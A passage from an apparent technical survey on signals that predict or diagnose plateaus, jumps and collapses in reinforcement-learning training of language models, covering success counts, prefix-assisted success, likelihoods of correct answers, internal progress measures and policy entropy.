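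The expected count of successful groups is easy to calculate only if the success rate, q, is known. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could calculate q almost exactly because the game lists every valid action and they knew which one would win. For a model that writes free text, estimating a success rate near 0.0001 to within about a third takes some 100,000 attempts, as many as in 130 training steps of 768 attempts each. Keeping a running tally of successful groups requires no extra attempts, but the published forecasts use the expected count from before training.

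Repeated problems also make the forecast too pessimistic, because the formula holds q at its starting value while practice raises it. In runs with equal numbers of groups, the forecast stayed at about 6 take-offs in 10, but the actual number rose from 6 to 10 as the researchers used fewer problems and repeated each one up to 64 times. Restarting from the original model loses that progress. With the same total budget, 9 of 10 seeds took off in one unbroken run, but only 3 of 10 did when the researchers divided the budget among eight fresh starts.

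### Success with a head start

When unaided success is too rare to measure, the model can start partway through a solution. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) places the first part of a reference solution in the model's answer and lets the model continue. κ(ρ) is the probability that the completed solution is correct when a fraction ρ of the reference solution is supplied. The curve starts at the unaided success rate, κ(0), and approaches 1 as ρ approaches 1.

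A simple calculation, not from the paper, shows why this curve can move while unaided success appears to be zero. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, and the policy has the same independent chance of getting each one right. With 80% of the solution supplied, only four steps remain.

| Chance of getting each step right | κ(0), unaided | κ(0.4) | κ(0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.004% | 0.2% | 13% |
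| 0.7 | 0.08% | 1.4% | 24% |
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 6.9% | 41% |

An improvement in the per-step success rate from 0.6 to 0.7 is almost undetectable in the first column, but a few hundred attempts would detect it in the last. Repeating the measurement periodically on a fixed set of problems and prefix lengths would track progress.

Beliaev's initial calibration used 512 problems, five prefix lengths from 0 to 0.8 and four attempts at each, for a total of 10,240 attempts. This is about as many as in 13 training steps of 768 attempts each, though attempts with a long prefix take less compute because the model writes less. Success fell as the prefix got longer in about 6% of comparisons between neighbouring lengths, mostly with long prefixes written in a style unlike the model's own.

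The paper uses κ(ρ) to steer training. A controller adjusts the prefix length to keep success near 50%, where groups contain the most contrast, and shortens the prefixes to zero by the end of training. The prefix length needed for 50% success could also measure progress, since it falls as the policy improves. However, the model in these runs also trained on the prefixed problems, and its unaided success on new problems rose throughout, so the runs do not show whether κ(ρ) would rise before unaided success in an ordinary run with a flat reward.

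Assisted success also may not always lead to unaided success. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B failed some problems on all 16 attempts. After training with prefixes, it solved about 17% of these problems unaided on a single attempt and about 22% within 16 attempts, so it still failed most of them. The 17% figure may overstate the improvement, because 16 failures on a problem are compatible with a true success rate as high as 17% before training.

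A model can get better at finishing solutions without learning how to begin them. A long prefix may even contain the answer, if the reference solution states it early and then checks it. Partial credit can be similarly misleading, as on DELTA's PREPEND puzzles, where it rose while full success stayed at zero. Short prefixes are a more convincing test because the model must do more of the work, but success with them is harder to measure.

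### The likelihood of known correct responses

The model's own probabilities can distinguish a success rate of one in a billion from one in a hundred million, which no realistic number of attempts can do. One pass through the model over a stored response known to be correct yields the probability of each token in its context, and the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the log-likelihood of the whole response. Scoring a few hundred stored responses this way takes far less computing time than generating new ones.

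The success rate is the sum of the probabilities of all correct responses, and any single response is usually a tiny part of that sum. A 500-token response with a geometric mean token probability of 0.9 has a probability of about 10⁻²³. The likelihood of a stored correct response may fall while the success rate rises, because the policy has shifted toward a shorter solution. It may also rise because the policy has learned the response's layout and phrasing without learning the decisive step.

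In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) found a more worrying decline in the likelihood of correct responses, in models learning to answer questions with a search engine. The likelihood stayed almost constant at first while reward rose. Between about steps 60 and 120 it fell steadily, although reward was still rising and gradient size was stable. Then it dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed. The paper's term for the failure of correct responses to gain likelihood is "lazy likelihood displacement".

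Penalizing wrong responses can also make correct ones less likely, because the two share parts, such as a sensible first search query. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of wrong responses retrieved the same documents as one in a correct response. The effect is stronger when the wrong responses are improbable. Deng and colleagues measured it directly by applying a single GRPO update to one question at a time and comparing the likelihood of its correct responses before and after. Between steps 120 and 140, that likelihood fell for more than half of the questions.

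In that run, the decline began about 60 steps before the collapse, so it might serve as a warning. This lead time comes from reading the curves afterwards, not from an alarm set in advance. The reward was rising, so the result is not evidence about a plateau.

The hammer experiments come closer to a plateau because they track the probability of a known winning action while the model still rarely takes it. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues measured this probability on separate test problems after 100 steps. In runs that saw each training problem eight times, it grew 2.5-fold, and 8 of 10 runs took off. In runs without repeats, it fell to 0.7 of its starting value, yet 6 of 10 still took off. An early rise may therefore be encouraging, but an early fall didn't rule out success. The overall reward in these games was well above zero, so the plateau was in the model's behaviour rather than its reward.

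### Prompts that succeed but never improve

All these measurements are more useful if occasional successes lead to more successes. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) show that occasional successes often don't. They trained three small models on mathematics problems and tracked the hard ones, which the model initially solved less than 10% of the time. After validation accuracy levelled off, they sampled 32 answers to each problem. They call a problem unlearnable if at least one attempt during training earned a reward but the final success rate is still below 10%.

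They repeated each training run three times and kept only the problems with the same outcome in all three. The last column below shows the remainder, which should be the problems that earned a reward in every run but improved in only some.

| Model | Unlearnable | Learned | No reward in at least one run | Mixed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 30.2% | 25.6% | 23.5% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.9% | 31.6% | 37.7% | 8.8% |
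| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 14.2% | 47.2% | 21.9% |

Among the hard problems that earned rewards and had a consistent outcome, roughly half never improved much. The average reward was rising in these runs, so only the curves for individual problems were flat. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the 10% cut-off is arbitrary, and a problem that went from 1% to 8% would count as unlearnable. Some of these problems may just be slow to learn.

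Several experiments suggest that most of the unlearnable problems are probably not just slow to learn. Chen and colleagues first equalised the supply of successes by sampling more attempts and reusing old successes, so that every group had one correct answer and seven wrong ones. The learnable problems improved more slowly, but the gap between them and the unlearnable ones remained. Loosening the clipping and removing the penalty for drifting from the reference model made no difference. Training on the unlearnable problems alone, with groups of 64 and many passes over the data, brought no meaningful gain in reward. Supervised training on correct solutions from a larger model improved results on the learnable problems, but the unlearnable ones still lagged.

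Training on easier problems did not help much either. The model readily learned simpler subproblems but still failed to combine them to solve the original problems, and training on the learnable problems first did not help.

Learnable and unlearnable problems differed in the direction of their updates, but not in the likelihood of correct responses under the starting model. For 100 problems of each kind, Chen and colleagues sampled 1,000 attempts per problem and calculated the gradient from the correct ones. Gradients for easy problems pointed in similar directions, while those for unlearnable problems resembled neither each other nor the gradients for other problems. Training on other problems is therefore unlikely to help with the unlearnable ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to flawed internal representations, which are difficult to repair with reinforcement learning.

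Correct answers to these problems also tended to come from worse reasoning, according to scores from the language model GPT-5-mini. In one example, the model being trained contradicts itself about the shape of a region, multiplies by an irrelevant factor and still arrives at the correct volume of 32. If each correct answer comes from a different lucky mistake, there is no common method to reinforce, which may explain why a problem's own successes do so little to help the model learn to solve it.

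The evidence for the representation account is correlational, and the study does not test gradient similarity as a detector on new problems. Such a detector would take a lot of compute, since sampling for the three sets of 100 problems took as many attempts as 390 training steps at 768 attempts per step. Tracking the success rate on each problem takes less compute but is slow to reveal small differences. At eight attempts per visit, distinguishing a 5% success rate from 10% takes dozens of visits to the same problem.

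These findings limit what the count of successful groups can predict. In the hammer games, successes add up because a success on one obstacle teaches a habit that applies to all the others, but successes on unrelated mathematics problems may not add up in this way. The same number of successful groups could therefore precede a jump in reward in one run and no jump in another.

A jump in reward on a hard problem may also be worthless. Chen and colleagues saw performance on some unlearnable problems improve sharply with much longer training, while validation accuracy fell. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports a similar result from ten runs, each trained on copies of a single problem that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had failed in all eight attempts. The reward stayed at zero in three runs and reached at least 0.98 in the other seven. Accuracy on MATH-500,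 a standard mathematics test, rose in four of those seven and fell in three, in the worst case from 64% to 48%.

In one harmful case, training had rewarded a response that gave only the final answer to a geometry problem. The model's average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46 over 58 steps. Most of that fall came in the first 20 steps, before test accuracy dropped.

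## Signs of learning inside the network

Success counts, head starts and likelihoods all measure a model's output, but its weights and activations can also change while its score is flat. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) defines a progress measure as a number computed from the state of training that predicts how long success will take. Many internal quantities change gradually during a plateau, but few meet this definition.

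### Hidden progress on parity

Barak and colleagues trained small networks on a task that gives no partial credit. Each input is a row of n values, all +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network has to learn which k positions determine the label. If n = 50 and k = 3, a guess with two of the three positions right agrees with the label exactly half the time, the same as a guess with none right. The error stays near 50% for most of training and then drops quickly.

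Three results suggest that the networks were not searching blindly, although a blind search could produce a similar curve. Some blind searches would succeed early by luck, but no network did in a million trials. The time to success depended mainly on the initial weights, and much less on which examples the network saw. Widening the network should speed up a blind search in proportion, but the benefit levelled off.

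The gradient favours the relevant positions from the first step. In an example with five values, two of them relevant, and a single unit whose weights all start at 1, the formula that Barak and colleagues derive gives the first step averaged over all inputs. It raises the weight on each relevant position by 3/16 of the learning rate and lowers each of the others by 1/16. Accuracy is still at chance, but the relevant positions already have larger weights. With n positions, k of them relevant, the difference shrinks roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2) as n grows, so it takes many examples to distinguish it from noise.

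Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This change grew steadily while loss and accuracy were flat, and it followed a different curve in a network trained on noise. They also proved, for an idealised network with k of at least 3, that the share of training time spent before the error falls to 49% approaches 100% as n grows.

In the parity task, every labelled example produces a gradient, even when the network is only guessing, whereas a GRPO group in which every attempt fails produces no gradient from the reward. Hidden progress at zero reward must therefore come from other sources, such as rare successes, partial credit or the easier prompts in Huang and colleagues' implicit curriculum. The closest counterpart to the parity plateau is the plateau near 50% in Ran-Milo and colleagues' chain-following task, where most groups contain both successes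 and failures.

### A plateau in a one-layer transformer

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) studies a transformer with one layer and one attention head, the component that controls how much each position draws on earlier ones. The model reads 16 numbers, copies the first, and then outputs the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. If the input starts 3, 5, 16, the output starts 3, 8, 4. Training is supervised and uses new examples at every step, so the model cannot memorise them.

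During the plateau, the model gets the first number right and does poorly on the rest. An all-or-nothing verifier would give no reward for this partial solution. If the model guessed the other 15 numbers at random, it would complete the sequence about once in 3 × 10¹⁸ attempts, so training on the same task with outcome reward might never leave the plateau. Partial solutions also appeared on other tasks, such as addition, where the model first learned the leading digit, which is the final carry.

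Gopalani and Hu tracked three other quantities:

| Measure | Definition | Course during training |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition frequency | Share of output tokens identical to the next one | Rises to about 0.8 in the first 50 steps, then falls |
| Representation similarity | Average cosine between the final hidden states at different output positions, leaving out the first | Rises to about 0.95, then falls |
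| Attention progress | Share of all attention that is on the positions the answer depends on | Rises throughout, from near 0 to near 0.8 |

If A_ij is the attention from position i to position j, and Ω is the set of pairs that the correct solution uses, then

attention progress = Σ_(i,j)∈Ω |A_ij| / Σ_(i,j) |A_ij|

Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but attention progress rose noticeably and repetition and similarity declined. All three changed before the loss dropped.

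Slow learning of attention seems to cause much of the delay. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start, the model converged sooner and similarity peaked at only about 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged the plateau. The plateau disappeared when they gave a new model the attention weights and embeddings from a finished run and trained only the rest. It remained when they supplied the finished feed-forward layer or embeddings but not the attention weights.

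Attention progress is the most informative of the three, but it requires knowing the list Ω. This list is easy to specify for sums of neighbouring numbers, but nobody has one for a competition mathematics problem.

Repetition and similarity can be measured without knowing the solution. Gopalani and Hu found the same pattern early in the pretraining of larger models. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, similarity started between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, it was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. But all these models started from random weights. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that is well past this stage, so there is little reason to expect the same rise and fall during a reward plateau. Near-identical responses may instead be a symptom of collapse, as in the early runs of Yu and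 colleagues.

### Measures that need no known solution

The best-known internal measures come from studies of grokking in networks that learn modular addition. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers usually train such a network to the end, work out the algorithm it has learned, derive a measure from that algorithm and apply the measure to earlier checkpoints. The algorithm for modular addition uses trigonometric identities and forms gradually during the plateau. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why accuracy can hide this gradual progress. A score that records only whether a quantity has passed a threshold can jump while the quantity rises smoothly.

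A measure based on the finished algorithm cannot be derived from a live run, because the network has not learned that algorithm yet. A previous run on a similar task could supply the measure, but only if the new run learns the same algorithm.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, avoids this problem with a measure called the commutator defect. From the current weights, take a gradient step on one random batch, A, and then a step on another, B. Go back to the same starting weights and take the steps in the opposite order. The defect is the distance between the two end points, scaled by the sizes of the steps:

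D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖)

Here g_A and g_B are the two gradients at the starting weights and η is the step size. If the gradient is the same everywhere nearby, the order makes no difference and D is zero. A large D means the loss surface is strongly curved.

Xu tested it on two supervised tasks, using transformers with about 150,000 and 1.5 million parameters. One task is to track the depth of nested brackets, and the other is to translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions. The alarm went off when the defect exceeded both 20 and ten times its early baseline. It went off before generalisation in all 15 bracket runs that generalised and in 11 of the 12 command runs that did. These results are more convincing because Xu had already used the same rule on modular arithmetic, rather than fitting it afterwards. But only two runs failed to generalise, too few to estimate how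 often the alarm would go off in a run that never learns.

The alarm also gives little indication of when learning will happen. For the command task, Xu fits the lead time as 0.149·T^1.18, where T is the step at which the network generalises. The slowest run generalised at about step 115,000, for which the formula gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, longer than the run itself. Another candidate signal, weight changes becoming less concentrated along a single direction, appeared before generalisation on the bracket task but after it on the command task.

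The defect may be undefined on a zero-reward plateau, because if every group in both batches fails, both reward gradients are zero and the formula divides zero by zero. With one or two successes per batch, the defect would probably depend heavily on which prompts happened to succeed.

### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient is another measure that doesn't require a known solution. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers neural networks, and it measures how complex a policy is. The coefficient is low when most small random changes to the trained network's weights barely affect performance, which means the policy depends on few precise settings, and high when most of these changes damage performance.

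Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the coefficient to reinforcement learning. They work with regret, G(w), which is the best achievable expected return minus the expected return with weights w. Around a local minimum w*, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose regret exceeds that of w* by less than ε. As ε shrinks, and ignoring logarithmic factors,

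V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. With a single weight and regret w², V(ε) is 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. For the flatter curve w⁴ it is 1/4. A weight with no effect adds nothing, while d independent weights that each behave like w² give d/2. A coefficient of 28 is therefore what 56 such weights would produce.

Their theorem concerns an idealised learner that keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights and updates it after every episode. After n episodes, the probability of a small region around a local minimum is governed by its free energy, which is approximately

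F_n ≈ nG_n + λ log n

where G_n is the regret at the minimum, estimated from those episodes. Regions with lower free energy have more probability. With few episodes a simple policy can win despite its higher regret, but the first term grows faster, so the better policy eventually takes over. The switch comes when n/log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in regret. For example, if the better policy has a coefficient higher by 98 and a regret lower by 0.1, the switch comes at about 8,900 episodes.

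The theorem assumes that no episode can return more than the best expected return from its starting state. This assumption holds if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy. For local minima that are not optimal, the theorem also requires a condition on the variance of the regret estimates. Real training updates a single set of weights by gradient steps, and Elliott and colleagues leave open how closely it follows the idealised learner.

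The test of this prediction uses a small grid in which a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese. The cheese is in the top-left corner more often than anywhere else. A convolutional network trained with a basic policy-gradient method controls the mouse. The policy typically passes through three phases. The mouse first moves up or left at random, then heads reliably for the top-left corner and collects the cheese if it lies on a suitable route, and finally goes straight to the cheese wherever it is. Regret is roughly constant within each phase and drops sharply between phases.

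Over 25 runs, the average coefficient was about 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. Elliott and colleagues call the two curves "opposing staircases" because the coefficient jumps up as regret drops. They do not show that it rises before regret drops. This is consistent with their theory, which predicts that the coefficient rises during the transitions.

In the third phase, the coefficient drifted down while regret stayed flat, apparently because training was finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. A change in the coefficient during a plateau therefore doesn't necessarily mean that another improvement is coming. The training settings were more useful for estimating when a transition would occur. A linear formula based on the discount rate and how often the cheese starts in the corner matched the step of the first transition to within about 9%, although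 Elliott and colleagues fitted it to runs they had already completed.

The mouse was already finding the cheese in many episodes during these plateaus. At zero reward, the coefficient would be much less useful to a monitor. If no nearby weights earn reward either, regret is the same for all of them and the coefficient is zero, whether or not the network is close to learning. If some nearby weights do earn reward, the current weights are not a local minimum of regret and the theorem does not apply.

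The amount of sampling required is another obstacle. Each estimate used five sampling chains of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 starting positions per step, or 144 million starting positions in all. At one attempt per starting position, that equals the number of attempts in 187,500 language-model training steps of 768 attempts each. Elliott and colleagues mention language models only as a subject for future work.

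### Language models under reinforcement learning

Studies of language models have used other internal measures, mostly in runs that were already earning reward. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for attention heads that become important during training. Every 100 steps, they estimated how much each connection in the model contributed to its output and kept the strongest connections as a "circuit". They call a head emergent if it is in the trained model's circuit but not in the original model's.

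When Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on worked solutions, emergent attention heads accumulated, and about half had appeared by step 100. Under GRPO, heads appeared and disappeared, and their number rose and fell with the accuracy reward. Park and colleagues do not show that the count changes before the reward does, but they measured only every 100 steps and could easily have missed a short lead.

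It is also unclear what the heads do. Park and colleagues took the heads that had emerged after 100 steps of training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and changed their strength in the original model. Halving it cut the score on the 2024 AIME from 13.3% to 3.3%, or from four of the 30 problems to one. On MATH, a broader test, the score rose from 56 to 63 when they halved the strength and to 60 when they increased it by 30%. So a model with more emergent heads is not necessarily more capable. The researchers also identified the circuits by contrasting the typical opening words of reasoning models with those of ordinary ones, so some heads may affect style more than problem-solving.

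Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked features instead of heads. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning. They trained one autoencoder on activations from all 13 checkpoints of a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, so that the features could be compared over time. The features changed smoothly, with the largest changes near the output.

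About 86% of the strengthening of features came before step 50, the first checkpoint after the start. Most of this strengthening was in features for formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the markers around formulas. The outcome reward required a correct answer inside a set wrapper, and the share of responses with the wrapper rose from 9% to 53% over the whole run. Accuracy regardless of format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%, which is within the margin of error. A monitor that measured only the amount of internal change would have raised an alarm while the model was mostly learning how to present its answers. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) also reports early internal change in models that process images and text. Probes on the deep language layers predicted the state of a game more accurately as training went on, and most of the gain came within the first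 three of 11 checkpoints.

Accuracy in the same run levelled off at one point because the schedule had reduced the learning rate. When Du and colleagues continued training from that point for 2,000 steps at a constant rate, accuracy measured regardless of format rose from 30% to 41%. Checking the learning rate is much easier than interpreting activations, so it should come first.

Their autoencoder also learns from checkpoints that a live monitor would not yet have. A tool fitted before training starts avoids this problem, but the directions it relies on may change during training. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) finds the direction in a model's activations that best separates reasoning from memorisation, and compares it before and after GRPO. The average cosine between the two directions was about 0.45, an angle of roughly 63 degrees, and agreement was lowest in the middle layers. A probe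 fitted at the start, including one meant to detect reward hacking, could therefore become less accurate, and someone would have to recheck it on labelled examples.

Even an accurate probe may find information that the policy does not use. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play noughts and crosses with GRPO. In the middle layers of the best model, representations of boards differed mainly by whose turn it was at first, and later by how far the game had progressed. Strategic situations, such as having to block a winning move, stayed weakly represented even as play improved. Nagar and Tan also gave the models boards that cannot occur in a real game. Probes distinguished these from legal boards perfectly at every layer (AUROC 1.00), yet the models still chose ordinary moves. A rising probe score during a plateau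 could likewise mean that the model has encoded something useful but is no closer to acting on it.

A more direct test would track an internal measure in pairs of runs like those on DELTA's HAS and PREPEND puzzles, where partial credit rose in much the same way but only HAS reached full success. To pass, the measure would have to differ between the two runs before the reward did.

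## Entropy, gradients and training stability

At every step, training software records several numbers that require neither extra attempts nor a known solution. The most widely watched are policy entropy and the size of the gradient, and another measures the mismatch between the program that generates the rollouts and the program that trains on them. Engineers use these numbers mainly to catch a run that is breaking down. The evidence for that use is much better than the evidence that the numbers can predict a jump in reward.

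### Policy entropy

Before writing each token, a language model gives a probability p_j to every token in its vocabulary. The entropy of that distribution is

H = −Σ p_j log p_j

Policy entropy is the average of H, the entropy of the next-token distribution, over all positions in a sample of rollouts. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at some position, the entropy there would be 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80, using natural logarithms. It would be 1.10, the maximum, if the three tokens were equally likely, and 0.11 if their probabilities were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

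Reinforcement usually lowers entropy because most winning responses are ones the policy already favoured. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive this for a simplified policy in which every token has its own adjustable score. One small training step changes the entropy by about

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log p, p·A)

where η is the learning rate, A is the advantage of each token, and the covariance weights tokens by their probability. Entropy falls when likely tokens have high advantages and can rise when unlikely ones do. The table applies one such step, with η = 1, to the three-token example.

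| Token that earns the reward | Probabilities of X, Y and Z after the step | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 0.700, 0.200, 0.100 | 0.80 |
| X, the most likely | 0.764, 0.154, 0.082 | 0.70 |
| Z, the least likely | 0.681, 0.205, 0.114 | 0.83 |

Cui and colleagues measured the covariance while training Qwen2.5-7B, treating each whole response as one choice. It stayed positive throughout, and its curve closely matched the rate at which entropy fell. A similar score for individual tokens averaged 5.65 for the top 0.02% and 0.003 for all tokens, so a few tokens had a very large influence. Penalising large changes to those tokens kept entropy higher and raised average accuracy on seven mathematics tests from 38.6% to 40.6%. With a 32-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 45.8% to 52.2%.

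The covariance was smaller on harder prompts. On a plateau, where the first successes are rare responses, the reward may therefore lower entropy only slightly, or even raise it. If every attempt fails, the reward has no effect on entropy.

### Whether accuracy costs entropy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. Entropy dropped steeply at first and then drifted towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and levelled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. One formula fitted the relationship in all their experiments:

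R = −a·exp(H) + b

R is accuracy on validation problems, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the training data. Entropy cannot fall below zero, so accuracy cannot exceed b − a. With invented values a = 20 and b = 60, accuracy is 27% at an entropy of 0.5 and 38% at 0.1, and its ceiling is 40%. On this account, the policy gains accuracy by losing entropy and stops improving when it has no entropy left.

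Using only the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models, the formula also predicted their accuracy over the next 200 steps, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming.

These runs had no entropy bonus (a term that rewards uncertainty) and no penalty for drifting from a reference model. They also excluded prompts that the policy always or never solved. Cui and colleagues doubt that the formula is universal, because studies with other models or older rollouts found different patterns.

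The formula cannot predict a jump from zero. If entropy changes while accuracy stays at zero, the best fit has a and b both near zero, so the predicted ceiling is also near zero. That forecast would be badly wrong for a run like the one on DELTA's HAS puzzles, which eventually solved the whole test set. If entropy is also constant, the data do not determine a and b.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) show in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* that a policy can gain accuracy without trading away entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an adjustable entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and fluctuated around that level. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising and overtook that of a run without the bonus, which had improved quickly and then levelled off. This does not contradict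 the formula from Cui and colleagues, because they left out runs with an entropy bonus.

Jin and colleagues also found that the correlation between entropy and accuracy depends on the test. The formula implies a rank correlation of −1. They measured −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, but +0.05 on the 2025 AIME and +0.63 on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. The correlation also depended on how they scored the model. On the 2023 AMC, another mathematics competition, it was −0.13 for average accuracy and +0.59 for pass@64.

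Lower entropy does not reliably improve accuracy. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for being certain, without checking any answers. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps, mostly because the models followed instructions better, and then declined, in some cases to below its starting level. A specialised mathematics model was an exception and kept improving. So if entropy falls during a plateau, the policy is becoming more certain, but possibly of wrong answers.

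### When entropy falls too low

Researchers call a fall to near-zero entropy "entropy collapse", although many of these runs level off rather than break down. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for its causes in a 7-billion-parameter model that already wrote long chains of thought. Their standard run sampled a batch of 16 attempts at each of 64 problems, then made one update. Entropy declined gradually and accuracy rose steadily. When they made two or four updates per batch, entropy fell to very low values within a few steps and accuracy stopped improving consistently.

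Extra updates could cause entropy to collapse in two ways. If the batch is split, each update uses fewer rollouts and is noisier. Every update after the first also learns from rollouts that an older version of the policy wrote. He et al. tested the effect of noise alone by making a single update on each batch of 16 or 32 problems. Entropy did not collapse, so the outdated rollouts are the more likely cause. Entropy still collapsed when they sampled 256 problems and made four updates. With single updates, the number of attempts per problem made little difference.

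Sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, had a larger effect. At a temperature of 0.6, entropy either started very low or fell to near zero within about 100 steps. Learning was slow at first and later stalled. A temperature of 1.0 gave better results.

These models were already earning rewards, and He and colleagues had removed problems that no initial attempt solved. Low entropy may do more harm on a zero-reward plateau, because a policy that keeps writing similar answers is less likely to produce its first correct one.

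Low entropy can also cause a plateau. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compares models that had different amounts of supervised training before GRPO. After 10 steps of GRPO, the minimum entropy of a model with 1 pass over the supervised data was 4.3 times that of a model with 5.8 passes. By step 400, the ratio was 12.3. In the Qwen models, the version with the most supervised training fell below a success rate of 8.3% early in GRPO, the rate at which half of all groups of eight attempts contain no success. The proposed mechanism is a cycle in which low entropy produces groups whose attempts all receive the same reward, these groups give no gradient, and the policy stagnates. Measuring entropy before and early in training could therefore give some warning of a plateau.

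### When entropy rises too high

Measures against low entropy can raise it too far. He et al. raised the upper clipping limit, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. Limits of 0.25 and 0.265 prevented entropy collapse and improved accuracy. At 0.28, the value recommended in *DAPO*, entropy rose sharply and accuracy did not improve.

The weight of an entropy bonus was just as hard to set. With a weight of 0.0001, entropy still fell towards zero, while with weights from 0.0005 to 0.01 it eventually rose sharply and the model collapsed. In another pair of runs, both with a weight of 0.001, entropy fell steadily on one mathematics dataset and rose steadily on the other.

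The entropy bonus is especially risky on a plateau. It still applies to groups with no successes, so it makes up a larger share of the update. He et al. discard such groups for this reason. If a run keeps them and never succeeds, the bonus may be almost the only term updating the policy, and entropy will rise for reasons unrelated to the task.

Penalising failures can also raise entropy. In the three-token example, lowering X from 0.7 to 0.6 and splitting the 0.1 equally between Y and Z raises entropy from 0.80 to 0.94. When only one response in a group of 16 solves a hard problem, the 15 failures all push down tokens that the policy currently favours.

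*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang et al., 2025) reports this in a run that trained Qwen3-8B-Base with the DAPO recipe. Entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80, and most of the increase came from responses with negative advantages. Accuracy rose too, but it levelled off after about step 100 while entropy stayed high and unstable. The policy was not exploring productively. Its most uncertain tokens included words such as "wait" and "perhaps" early on, but later they were mostly stock connectives such as "so" and "let".

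One proposed remedy replaces the group mean with a quantile as the baseline. In the illustrated setting, when no more than 60% of a group's responses are correct, only the correct ones produce an update, so failures on hard problems are not penalized. Entropy remained stable and accuracy continued to improve.

In the worst cases, the reward collapses too. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward collapse as beginning at step t if the reward drops below half its value at t within the next 50 updates and stays there for at least 10 consecutive updates. By this definition, Qwen3-4B collapsed near steps 160 and 200 on two datasets, and Gemma3-4B near steps 360 and 600. In each case, entropy rose sharply as the collapse began, but the paper reports no lead time.

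YSS and colleagues also estimated how much each token's update would change entropy, and added up the estimates over the run. The total began to climb at about the same point as entropy itself, so it gave no obvious advance warning either. The estimates were more useful for deciding which updates to discard. Discarding the updates that would raise entropy most kept all four model and dataset combinations stable to the end of their runs. When the researchers also discarded the updates that would lower entropy most, all four collapsed earlier than with no filter. This is good evidence that rising entropy helps cause collapse.

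Their definition of collapse doesn't work on a zero-reward plateau, where the reward can't fall any further. Applied to unsmoothed rewards, it would also produce false alarms, because a step with one success followed by ten steps with none would count as a collapse. At a success rate of one in 10,000 and 768 attempts per step, about 46% of steps with one success would trigger this false alarm.

### Disagreement between sampling and training software

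Large runs usually generate rollouts with one program and compute updates with another. Both programs use the same weights, but their arithmetic differs slightly, so they give different probabilities to the same token. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, describe the difference with the ratio

ρ = (probability in the training program) / (probability in the sampling program)

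If the sampling program gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the training program gives it 0.49, ρ is 0.49/0.50 = 0.98. The standard deviation of ρ over all tokens in a step measures the mismatch, and would be zero if the programs agreed.

The average difference between token probabilities in the sampling and training programs can hide extreme cases. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that a single token often triggers the collapse of a whole sequence. Such a token might have a probability above 0.4 in the sampling program and only 0.01 in the training program, while the probabilities of the other tokens differ by about 0.001.

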